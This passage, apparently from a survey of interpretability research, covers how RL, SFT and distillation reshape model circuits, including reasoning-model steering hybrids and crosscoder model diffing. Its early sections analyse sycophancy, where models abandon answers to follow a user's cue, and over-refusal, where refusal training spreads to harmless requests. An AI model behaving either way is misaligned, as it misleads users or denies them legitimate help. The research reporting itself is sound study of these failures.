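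Suppose a cue adds 30 points to the wrong option's probability before RL and 36 after it. If giving the later checkpoint the earlier one's attention lowers the effect to 32 points, the swap removes 4 of the 6 points that RL added, and M is 4/6, or 0.67. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 to 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.61 to 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B, depending on which checkpoint received the other's attention.

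RL therefore seems to have strengthened a circuit that was already active in chat format, largely through changes in where the middle layers attend. Those layers already had a role in pretraining's version of the model. When the researchers scaled the middle layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its natural level in the base Llama model, the cue's effect rose from 5 to 23 points. (Whether RL also makes reasoning models use old habits more often, such as checking their work, is a question for the next section.)

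As with patching Goat's value fetchers into Llama, the swap shows only what the difference passes through, and the weights that RL changed may be further upstream. In the first round of controls for Tulu, some random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the chosen six layers. All of these sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then drew twenty new random sets for each of the two model families, excluding the chosen layers and the layers with readers and writers. Each new set moved less than 30% of the difference.

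### Outside multiple choice

The circuit matters much less when a model answers in its own words. On open trivia questions with a stated opinion, patching the circuit reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama, it reversed 4 of 56 switches, while the best random set of heads reversed 3.

Chen and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in Llama, where eight of the ten early heads that mattered most for following an opinion on multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten on open trivia questions. The two results are compatible because the most important heads may still not be enough to change an answer. Chen and colleagues compared which heads had the largest effects, while Gupta and colleagues counted how many answers changed back. The two studies also selected partly different heads. Chen and colleagues also found that a distinct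 set of heads suppresses the model's original answer when a user only asks "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, so a single circuit is unlikely to explain every kind of sycophancy.

Gupta and colleagues recorded pass criteria for many of their tests in advance, though no outside source confirms the dates in their log. They list thirteen criteria that they missed, including those for the first set of controls for the attention swap, which makes it easier to see which claims are firm. They have good evidence that base models can follow cues and that a small change makes them do so in chat format. It is less certain that one particular set of readers and writers carries the effect from pretraining to the final model.

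### Refusals that follow pretraining's circuits

Cue-following was a side effect, but developers also try to change what triggers a circuit deliberately, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests. Sometimes the model then refuses harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) traced one cause of over-refusal in two-layer transformers.

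Each prompt contained four short strings with answers, followed by a fifth string without one. Within a prompt, the answer was always the string's first symbol or always its last, and the model had to infer which rule applied. Some models were trained on an even mixture of the two tasks throughout pretraining. Others started with 90% of prompts using the last-symbol rule and moved gradually to an even mixture. All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the even mixture throughout.

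Among the models that succeeded, the researchers ablated the attention heads of the second layer and measured accuracy on each task.

| Pretraining | Copy-first after ablation | Copy-last after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture throughout | 52% | 43% |
| Copy-last mostly first | 2% | 99% |

The even mixture had produced one circuit for both tasks, while the uneven start had produced largely separate ones. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing a second, which made up 10% of the training examples. Models with a shared circuit often refused the second task too, especially early in fine-tuning, but models with separate circuits seldom did.

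Patching showed that this happened because refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for the two tasks before fine-tuning. Training had therefore attached a new output to whatever circuit already distinguished the tasks. If the shop's model used one circuit for both delivery days and return deadlines, training it to refuse questions about returns would probably make it refuse some questions about deliveries too.

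Over-refusal was also lower in models with more specialized circuits across a range of training settings, including the rare cases where an even mixture had produced separate circuits. This suggests that the circuits matter, not just the order of the training data. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not directly separate a shared circuit and check whether over-refusal fell. They also don't know whether the result holds in large models, which learn many tasks at once.

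In a second experiment, they pretrained small transformers on short profiles of people, some of which broke rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". They then fine-tuned the models only on profiles that followed the rules. After fine-tuning, the models rarely broke a rule when writing profiles freely, whatever the order of the pretraining data. But when asked directly for Bob's job, models that had seen rule-breaking profiles at a constant rate during pretraining gave more probability to wrong answers than models that had seen mostly rule-following profiles first.

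## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning compared with distillation

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It may restate the problem, try an approach, check the result, then write "Wait" and try something else. Developers usually make one from a base model, either by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check or by distillation from an existing reasoning model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distilled its large model DeepSeek-R1 by training several smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's solutions.

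Reinforcement learning and distillation can both raise scores on hard mathematics by tens of points. The base model has presumably read many worked solutions in pretraining, including some in which the writer notices a mistake. It may therefore already be able to carry out each kind of step, and need to learn only when to use it. Training would then change what triggers the steps, as with the attention heads that follow a hint, but each step would have to be triggered at the right moments throughout a long answer.

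Distilled reasoning models differ visibly from ordinary models mainly in a few behaviours. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five of DeepSeek's distilled models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote about twice as many sentences, and a larger share of those sentences expressed uncertainty or switched to another approach (backtracking). Restating the problem and drawing deductions took up similar shares of the answers in both groups.

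### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 300 of its solutions and had GPT-4o mark where it changed approach. Both the distilled model and the base Llama then read the same solutions. The researchers recorded activations in layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each change, which is usually near the start of the previous sentence. For each model they computed

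v = mean(h before backtracking) − mean(h overall)

The vectors from the base and distilled models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Ward and colleagues added each vector to each model as it wrote, and measured backtracking by counting how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared. The base model's vector caused about as much backtracking in the distilled model as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector caused any in the base model.

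The two models therefore share a representation of something that tends to come before a change of approach, but not the response to it. In the shop example, it is as if the carrier head already brought the weekday to the last position, but no later block turned it into the next day. The mechanism's input is old, and at least some of what acts on it appears to be new.

The similarity of the vectors is weak evidence by itself. Both models read the same text, and one started from the other's weights, so many concepts would probably have similar directions in both. The steering result is more informative. Ward and colleagues compared the vector with random noise, with the average activation, and with vectors from sentences that set up a problem or draw a deduction. The vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these, although noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. The vector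 does not directly raise the logits of words like "wait" or "but", so it must act through later layers.

What the direction represents is still unclear. It is active through much of a solution, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. It also works only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking. They studied a single reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof.

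The failure in the base model also does not prove that the model cannot backtrack. It might need a second signal that these vectors do not supply, or it might respond to a different direction. A researcher could search for such a direction by training one.

### Building a hybrid of two models

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) carried out this search for whole solutions, not just backtracking. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes every token and a reasoning model chooses which kind of step to push it towards. The following account uses the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They built the hybrid differently in the first preprint.

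The method starts with a list of the kinds of steps that the reasoning model takes. The researchers average the model's activations over each sentence of its solutions, which gives one vector x per sentence. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each vector using only a few active entries and reconstructs it from them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc)), and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

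TopK keeps the three largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and training brings x̂ as close to x as possible. Interpretability researchers normally give z far more entries than x. Here z has between 5 and 50, so the network has to sort the sentences into broad groups. Another language model reads examples from each group and names the group.

The categories are rather uneven. The ten for the smallest RL-trained model include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations", but also "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which is a subject, not a way of reasoning. The researchers reported in the preprint that the directions for different categories were nearly parallel, and they relied on a language model's judgment to establish that the categories were distinct. They argue that their main finding depends only on having a reasonable set of categories, not on this particular one.

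Next, the researchers train one steering vector for each category. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions, and they find the positions where its most likely next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote. The autoencoder labels each of these positions with a category c. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the base model assigns more probability to the reasoning model's token:

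h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c

Here h is the base model's activation, V_c is the category's vector, and α is how strongly that vector is applied. A second small network calculates α from h. About half of the 9,794 training questions come from a collection of competition mathematics, and none appear in the test benchmarks.

The base model writes the solution to a new problem. As it writes, the reasoning model processes the text so far, and the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's current activation. At some positions, the hybrid adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations. In one example, the problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gives a maximum of 1, then writes that this looks too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reaches the correct answer, 17.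 The base model alone gets the problem wrong. The hybrid steered about 12% of the tokens in this solution, using six categories.

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by how much of the difference between the two models the hybrid makes up:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

If the base model solves 60% of problems, the reasoning model 85% and the hybrid 80%, the hybrid recovers 20 points of the 25-point gap, or 80% of it.

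### Nine pairs of models

The preprint covered five pairs and reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap. It concluded that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and suggested that this may also hold for distillation. The ICML version adds four pairs from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applies RL directly to Qwen base models. The hybrid recovers about 76% of the gap for these RL-trained models and about 11% for the distilled ones.

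The 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%, which would put QwQ at roughly 20%. The preprint's 91% also came from QwQ, which Venhoff and colleagues treated there as an RL-trained model. The later version lists it as trained with a mixture of SFT and RL.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered on MATH500, preprint | Tokens steered on MATH500, ICML version |
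|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 58.2% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 57.1% | 23.4% |
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | Not tested | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | Not tested | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | Not tested | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | Not tested | 12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT and RL | 91% | 22.7% |

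MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Across all three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid steered 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL-trained models, 12% to 24% for the distilled models, and 22% to 29% for QwQ. The distilled models and QwQ therefore needed steering more often, and it helped them less.

In the preprint, the two larger distilled models did much better than the two smaller ones on MATH500. Results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, are harder to compare by size because some gaps are tiny. Recovery for the 32B distilled model was 82% there, but that is only 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. The 1.5B distilled model scored lower than its base model, so there was no gap to recover.

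### What the reasoning model supplies

The hybrid relies on a complete reasoning model, which processes the text alongside the base model and chooses the category at each step. These choices include when to check an answer, which may be a large part of reasoning well. In the quadratic example, checking the first answer was useful because that answer was wrong. If the reasoning model's activations reflected the mistake, the hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model could have detected it.

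The reasoning model contributed even more in the preprint. At each steered position, the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. For the smaller models it also tried several spans of text, which made 50 settings per position. The ICML version instead calculates the strength from the base model's own activation, which is a considerable improvement.

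Venhoff and colleagues argued in the preprint that as few as 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of different problems. The vectors themselves do contain too little, but the choice among them also carries information. Each choice from ten categories can convey up to about 3.3 bits. In a solution of 1,000 tokens with 12% of the tokens steered, that allows up to about 400 bits, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. The actual amount must be much smaller than 400 bits, because the next kind of step is often obvious from the text. Still, the small number of vectors does not rule out that the reasoning model guides the base model towards particular answers.

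The preprint's controls, which used Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ as the reasoning model, give some idea of where the gain came from. This version of the hybrid also had a general vector, trained on random samples of QwQ's solutions to capture what the solutions have in common.

| Setup | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
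| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and trained vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right vector for each moment added about 7 points, which supports the claim that timing matters. But the general vector, which contains no information about which step to take next, had already added more than 13. Nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain therefore came from something closer to the single direction that made the base Llama follow hints. As Venhoff and colleagues describe them, none of the three controls removes the reasoning model's choice among candidate tokens, so that choice may account for part of those 13 points. The base model's score is also uncertain, since the preprint gives it as 59.4% in another comparison on the same benchmark.

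For the ICML version, the researchers ran controls only on the RL-trained pairs, so they did not check whether the vectors and classifier worked as intended for the distilled models, where recovery was low. Training the classifier on the base model's activations instead of the reasoning model's could show how much the classifier contributes. If recovery stayed high, the base model would already contain most of the information about when to take each step. The direction that Ward and colleagues found suggests that it contains some of this information for backtracking.

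### What training the vectors adds

The hybrid leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but it still involves training. With 1,536-dimensional activations and ten categories, the vectors and the network that sets their strength have about 800,000 trained parameters. Venhoff and colleagues fitted them to the reasoning model's text, trained three sets from different random starts and kept the set that did best on held-out questions. This is effectively a small fine-tuning run, and it used far more examples than the 200 that were enough to make the base Llama follow hints.

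The trained parts, however, can only push the activation at any one position along a single fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the text. Such a push cannot contain a procedure for solving quadratics or multiplying numbers, so the base model's later layers must do the calculations. In the RL-trained pairs, the base model also writes about nine in ten tokens without any push. High recovery is therefore good evidence that the base model could already carry out most of the steps.

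Part of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. The base model receives only a question and the start of an answer, while the ORZ models receive instructions on how to present the result. For the smallest ORZ model, between a quarter and a third of the steered tokens on the two main benchmarks fell under "Answer Declarations", the category for stating a final result. If the base model sometimes failed because it didn't state its answer clearly, a vector for that category would recover those points without improving its reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors rather than the wording, but this also leaves a larger gap for the vectors to close. A step-by-step prompt, which the preprint used, might close some of that gap without any vectors.

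### Why low recovery is hard to interpret

The 8.5% does not by itself show that distillation builds mechanisms the base model lacks. The same four pairs of base and distilled models averaged 34% on MATH500 and 51% on GSM8K in the preprint, and only the prompts, the training of the vectors and the rules for applying them had changed since then. The preprint's figures may be inflated because the reasoning model was helping to select tokens, but the gap shows that the result depends heavily on the method.

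With the 14B distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the hybrid's steered tokens fell under "Problem Restatement" and 17% under "Metacognitive Markers", phrases about the model's own thinking. The hybrid had practically no separate vector for calculating, checking a result or trying an example, so it could have failed even if the base model had a good mechanism for each of these. In the preprint, the autoencoder for this model had only five categories.

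The researchers also cut off the reasoning models' training solutions at 2,048 tokens. Models distilled from R1 tend to write at length, so the vectors may have been trained on few examples of long solutions recovering from a mistake and reaching an answer. The base model may also contain a mechanism that no fixed direction activates. For example, it might need a particular arrangement of attention, which a single vector cannot easily produce.

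We would still expect this difference between RL and distillation, because an RL-trained model learns from its own solutions rather than a teacher's, so its text probably stays closer to what the base model would write. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this in a simplified setting, where RL strengthens every valid strategy the base model already uses, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates. In its experiments, SFT on solutions from a Qwen model did less damage to another Qwen model than to a Google Gemma model. The effect of distillation may therefore depend on how closely the teacher resembles the student.

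The comparison between the nine pairs is not controlled, because the RL-trained and distilled models differ in training questions, solution length and, in most cases, base model. Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, came closer to a controlled comparison by applying RL and SFT to the same model with the same mathematics problems and similar settings. RL brought only small gains on mathematics but damaged other abilities less than SFT did. They conclude that RL amplifies existing capabilities and SFT replaces them, though a loss of old abilities does not show that the new ones use new circuits. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that suggest SFT, too, mostly reshapes behaviour instead of creating new reasoning abilities. Attention heads that emerge in reasoning training, or new features found with transcoder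 adapters, which model how fine-tuning changed the MLP blocks, would be stronger evidence of new circuits than low recovery is.

Researchers have argued about the same question using test scores alone. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that RL raises pass@1 but the base model catches up or overtakes when k is large. This suggests that RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum review, adds that distillation from a better model seems to bring real improvement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counters that prolonged RL lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned something new, and reports that some problems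 the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves, where RL can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one. Even 256 failures do not show that a capability is absent, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

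### Which circuits survive RL and SFT

If RL mainly changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms, it should leave those mechanisms more intact than SFT does. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic, concluding that RL changes the final output distribution but not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits directly. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on science questions, one with SFT and the other with SFT followed by RL. To find the circuit for chemistry questions in each model, they used training to select which attention heads to patch with outputs from an altered question, much as Prakash and colleagues did for the boxes.

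| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the starting circuit's heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 297 of 576 | | |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After SFT and RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column gives the overlap expected by chance. A random set of 265 of the model's 576 heads would contain, on average, 46% of any other set. Because the circuits are so large, the SFT model's overlap with the starting circuit is only slightly above chance, while the RL model's is clearly above it. We don't know how much overlap the method would find if researchers ran it twice on the same unchanged model, so we can't tell how far either result falls below that baseline. If two such runs shared only 70% of their heads, RL would have preserved nearly all of the starting circuit.

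In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the SFT model kept 63.5% of the starting heads after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two, while the RL model went from 69.8% to 72.5%. The RL model started from the SFT model but ended up closer to the original than its starting point was. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL can restore parts of a circuit that earlier training disrupted. SFT may instead have left those heads working but reduced their influence, so that the search no longer selected them.

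The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and following instructions. The circuit that the researchers traced is for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so its survival does not explain why the model kept those earlier abilities. To explain that, the researchers would need to trace the circuits for those abilities.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) offers a competing explanation that does not involve circuits. It found that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence. It argues that RL forgets less because, among the many ways to solve a new task, it favours ones close to the original model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a larger KL divergence for their RL model than for their SFT model, even though the RL model had forgotten less, and suggest that output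 distance may be an unreliable guide to internal change. The two results conflict less directly than this implies, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones.

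## Searching for features that only the fine-tuned model has

Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of heads and MLP blocks unchanged, so every head in a fine-tuned model's circuit also exists in the base model. But a feature can be new, because training can give meaning to a direction in the activations that meant nothing before. Researchers look for such features by training one sparse dictionary on the activations of both models.

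### One dictionary for two models

Most sparse autoencoders have tens of thousands of entries, far more than the one in the hybrid reasoning models, so they can break each of the model's activations down into a few specific concepts. Each entry is called a latent (a term unrelated to "latent capabilities") and is a researcher's estimate of a feature. A latent has an activation, which is how strongly it is present at a given point in a text, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction.

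Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the method to pairs of models. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single activation fⱼ for each latent j, but it learns a separate decoder direction dⱼ for each model:

reconstruction of a model's activation = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(model) + constant

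Training minimizes

loss = squared error (base) + squared error (tuned) + μ · Σⱼ fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖)

The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive on any given text. It also shrinks a decoder direction that does little to improve the reconstruction. A latent that matters only in the fine-tuned model should therefore end up with a base direction of length zero, and researchers use the two lengths to sort the latents:

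Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(tuned)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

If the lengths are 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, Δ is 0.975. Features with a Δ of at least 0.9 count as fine-tuned-only, those with a Δ of up to 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. Lindsey and colleagues called their model-comparison results very preliminary and noted that the method produced many features they did not understand.

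### How a shared concept can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look unique to the fine-tuned model even though the base model also has the concept.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose both of the shop's models represent the next weekday along the same direction, with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. If the latent's activation is 1, a decoder direction of length d adds (s − d)² + μd to the loss, where s is the concept's strength in that model. The best length is s − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. When μ is 0.8, the best length is 0.6 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. Δ is then 1, even though the base model also represents the concept.

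The other artifact is latent decoupling. Suppose the concept is equally strong in both models, but the base model represents it only in ordinary sentences such as "Today is Tuesday, so tomorrow is", while the fine-tuned model also represents it in order notes. Two different dictionaries fit this case equally well.

| | Active on ordinary sentences | Active on order notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible dictionary | One shared latent | One fine-tuned-only latent |
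| Misleading dictionary | One base-only latent and one fine-tuned-only latent | The same fine-tuned-only latent |

If every nonzero direction has length 1, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Both also incur a penalty of 2μ on an ordinary sentence and μ on an order note, so the loss does not favor the sensible dictionary over the misleading one. In the misleading dictionary, the whole concept of the next weekday seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

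To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly new latent they can find in the base model's activations h. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent that best fits each model:

β(model) = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β · f · d(tuned) − h(model)‖², and ν = β(base) / β(tuned)

A ν near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ν near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example ν is 0.3, and in the decoupling example it is 0.5 if half of the texts are ordinary sentences. The researchers also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs, which shows decoupling, and for the part it fails to reconstruct, which shows shrinkage.

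The corrected training method, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, an average of 100 per token in the main experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the decoder directions towards zero length. The sensible dictionary also has an advantage under this limit, because it uses one latent for an ordinary sentence instead of two.

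### How many latents survive

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 73,728 latents for the middle layer. The researchers then repeated it on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ν is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Apparent fine-tuned-only latents, L1 | Of these, false | Apparent fine-tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
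|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat, then medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled, then RL on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The cutoff of 0.6 is lenient. With a stricter cutoff of 0.2, Minder and colleagues found that only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents for Gemma passed, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. The BatchTopK crosscoder therefore finds more latents that are clearly specific to the chat model, even though far fewer of its latents have a Δ above 0.9.

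The starting models for medical training and RL had already been fine-tuned, so the zeros in these rows do not test what pretraining supplied. BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents, so it may have missed features that the training added. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a new one that reduces it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget, which removes this bias. They found more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

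The size of the dictionary can also affect how often exclusive latents are active. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on more of the text than shared latents and to mix several concepts. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors. There, the difference in how often the latents are active appears with 1,024 latents for 700 factors and disappears with 4,096 latents for 450, so it can come partly from training the dictionary rather than from the models.

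### What the survivors represent

The chat-only latents that BatchTopK found in Gemma are mostly easy to interpret. One activates strongly on "When were you scared?", addressed to the model, and much less on "When are people scared?" Another activates when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal, including one that activates on an insult about a nationality but not on a request for bomb-making instructions.

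About 40% of the apparently new features are active mainly on the markers that divide a chat into turns, which makes it harder to judge whether they are new. Gupta and colleagues found that the base version of this model handles the chat format badly, so it could lack a representation of "the user is wrong" at a chat marker but still have one when it processes an argument in a novel.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations in the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between this output and the chat model's own. Over nine tokens near the start of a response, adding the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ removed 50% of the divergence, while adding the other half removed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder,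 ranking by latent scaling picked out the important latents, but ranking by Δ did not.

The test supports BatchTopK as a way of ranking latents, but it is weaker evidence about the 134 chat-only latents, which make up under a tenth of the half that did well. It also cannot show whether the base model could have used the same directions, because the later layers belonged to the chat model. The crosscoder's dictionary is also incomplete. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than all the latents together did.

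Minder and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. Even the sensible dictionary in the shop example contains a fine-tuned-only latent for order notes, although the base model uses the same direction in ordinary sentences. This latent would pass the latent scaling test, because the base model lacks the concept on order notes. Minder and colleagues found signs of this problem in the L1 crosscoder, which had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents pointing in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so fine-tuning may have changed only when some of these concepts are active.

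A sparse autoencoder first trained on the base model could help here. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train one on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder as well so they can follow how each existing latent changes.

### A new computation on old representations

Crosscoders compare what two models represent, but a model can learn a new computational step between two things it already represents. The shop's base model might have directions for both Tuesday and Wednesday but nothing that leads from the first to the second. Fine-tuning could add that step without adding a new representation.

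Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for changes in computation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. Alongside each of the base model's MLP blocks they trained a transcoder adapter T, a small network that supplies what fine-tuning changed:

MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(tuned)(x), where T(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

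Each adapter feature detects one pattern in the residual stream and writes one direction back into it. Each of the 28 layers has 8,192 features, but on average only 0.1 to 10 per layer are active at any token, depending on the adapter. All other parts, including the attention heads, come from the reasoning model.

| Model | Tokens where its top prediction differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
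| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLP blocks | 28.5% |
| The same, plus the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same, plus the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLP blocks retrained directly | 8.5% |

With the adapters, the model wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of that model's accuracy gains. Without the adapters, it showed little sign of reasoning, so the attention changes were not enough by themselves. The comparison does not show whether the MLP changes would have been enough without the attention changes.

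Hu and colleagues warn that an adapter feature's computation is new by construction, because the adapter models only the difference between the two models' MLP blocks. The texts that activate a feature show what triggers this new computation, but not whether the base model already had the representation that the feature reads.

A feature that an adapter learns may not even represent a new computation. Suppose the shop's base model already had a next-day block, and fine-tuning only doubled its output. The difference between the old and new blocks would be one extra copy of the same step, so an adapter would learn a feature that takes in Tuesday and outputs Wednesday, just as it would if the base model had no such step. To tell whether fine-tuning strengthened a step or created it, a researcher also has to check what the base block does with the same input.

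Hu and colleagues traced where the adapter features get their input for one behaviour, writing "Wait" and similar hesitation words. They found 4,812 features that promote such words and 811 that are active on the formatting of the prompt. Removing both groups cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and more than halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding only these features to the model with the base MLP blocks was enough to make it write hesitation words.

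In the examples they traced, the features that promote hesitation depended on few other adapter features. Most of the remaining influence came from the text through the base model's MLP blocks, which suggests that the new features rely on the base model's existing representations. This fits the finding by Ward and colleagues that base Llama already had a direction associated with backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. This interpretation is not quite certain, because the attention heads came from the reasoning model and may have brought in information that the base model's heads would not have.

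A language model judged only 8.6% of a sample of adapter features to be about reasoning, compared with 37% about technical subjects and 48% about general language. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have worked more by adding domain knowledge than by adding mechanisms for reasoning. I doubt the counts can show this, because the judge saw examples from reasoning transcripts, which are full of technical content. A feature that is active on algebra may also change how the model handles algebra without storing any new fact about it. Even a small share of features can have a large effect, as the hesitation features do with just 2.4% of the total.

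### Small changes that a crosscoder misses

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe one false fact, poses the opposite problem. The change is small and appears rarely, so it barely affects the reconstruction error, and a crosscoder uses its fixed capacity on shared latents rather than on the change.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

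delta loss = ‖(h(tuned) − h(original)) − Σⱼ fⱼ · (dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(original))‖²

The sum includes only 80% of the latents. The other 20% are reserved for what the models share, so they cannot explain the difference. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which makes systematic differences easier to detect.

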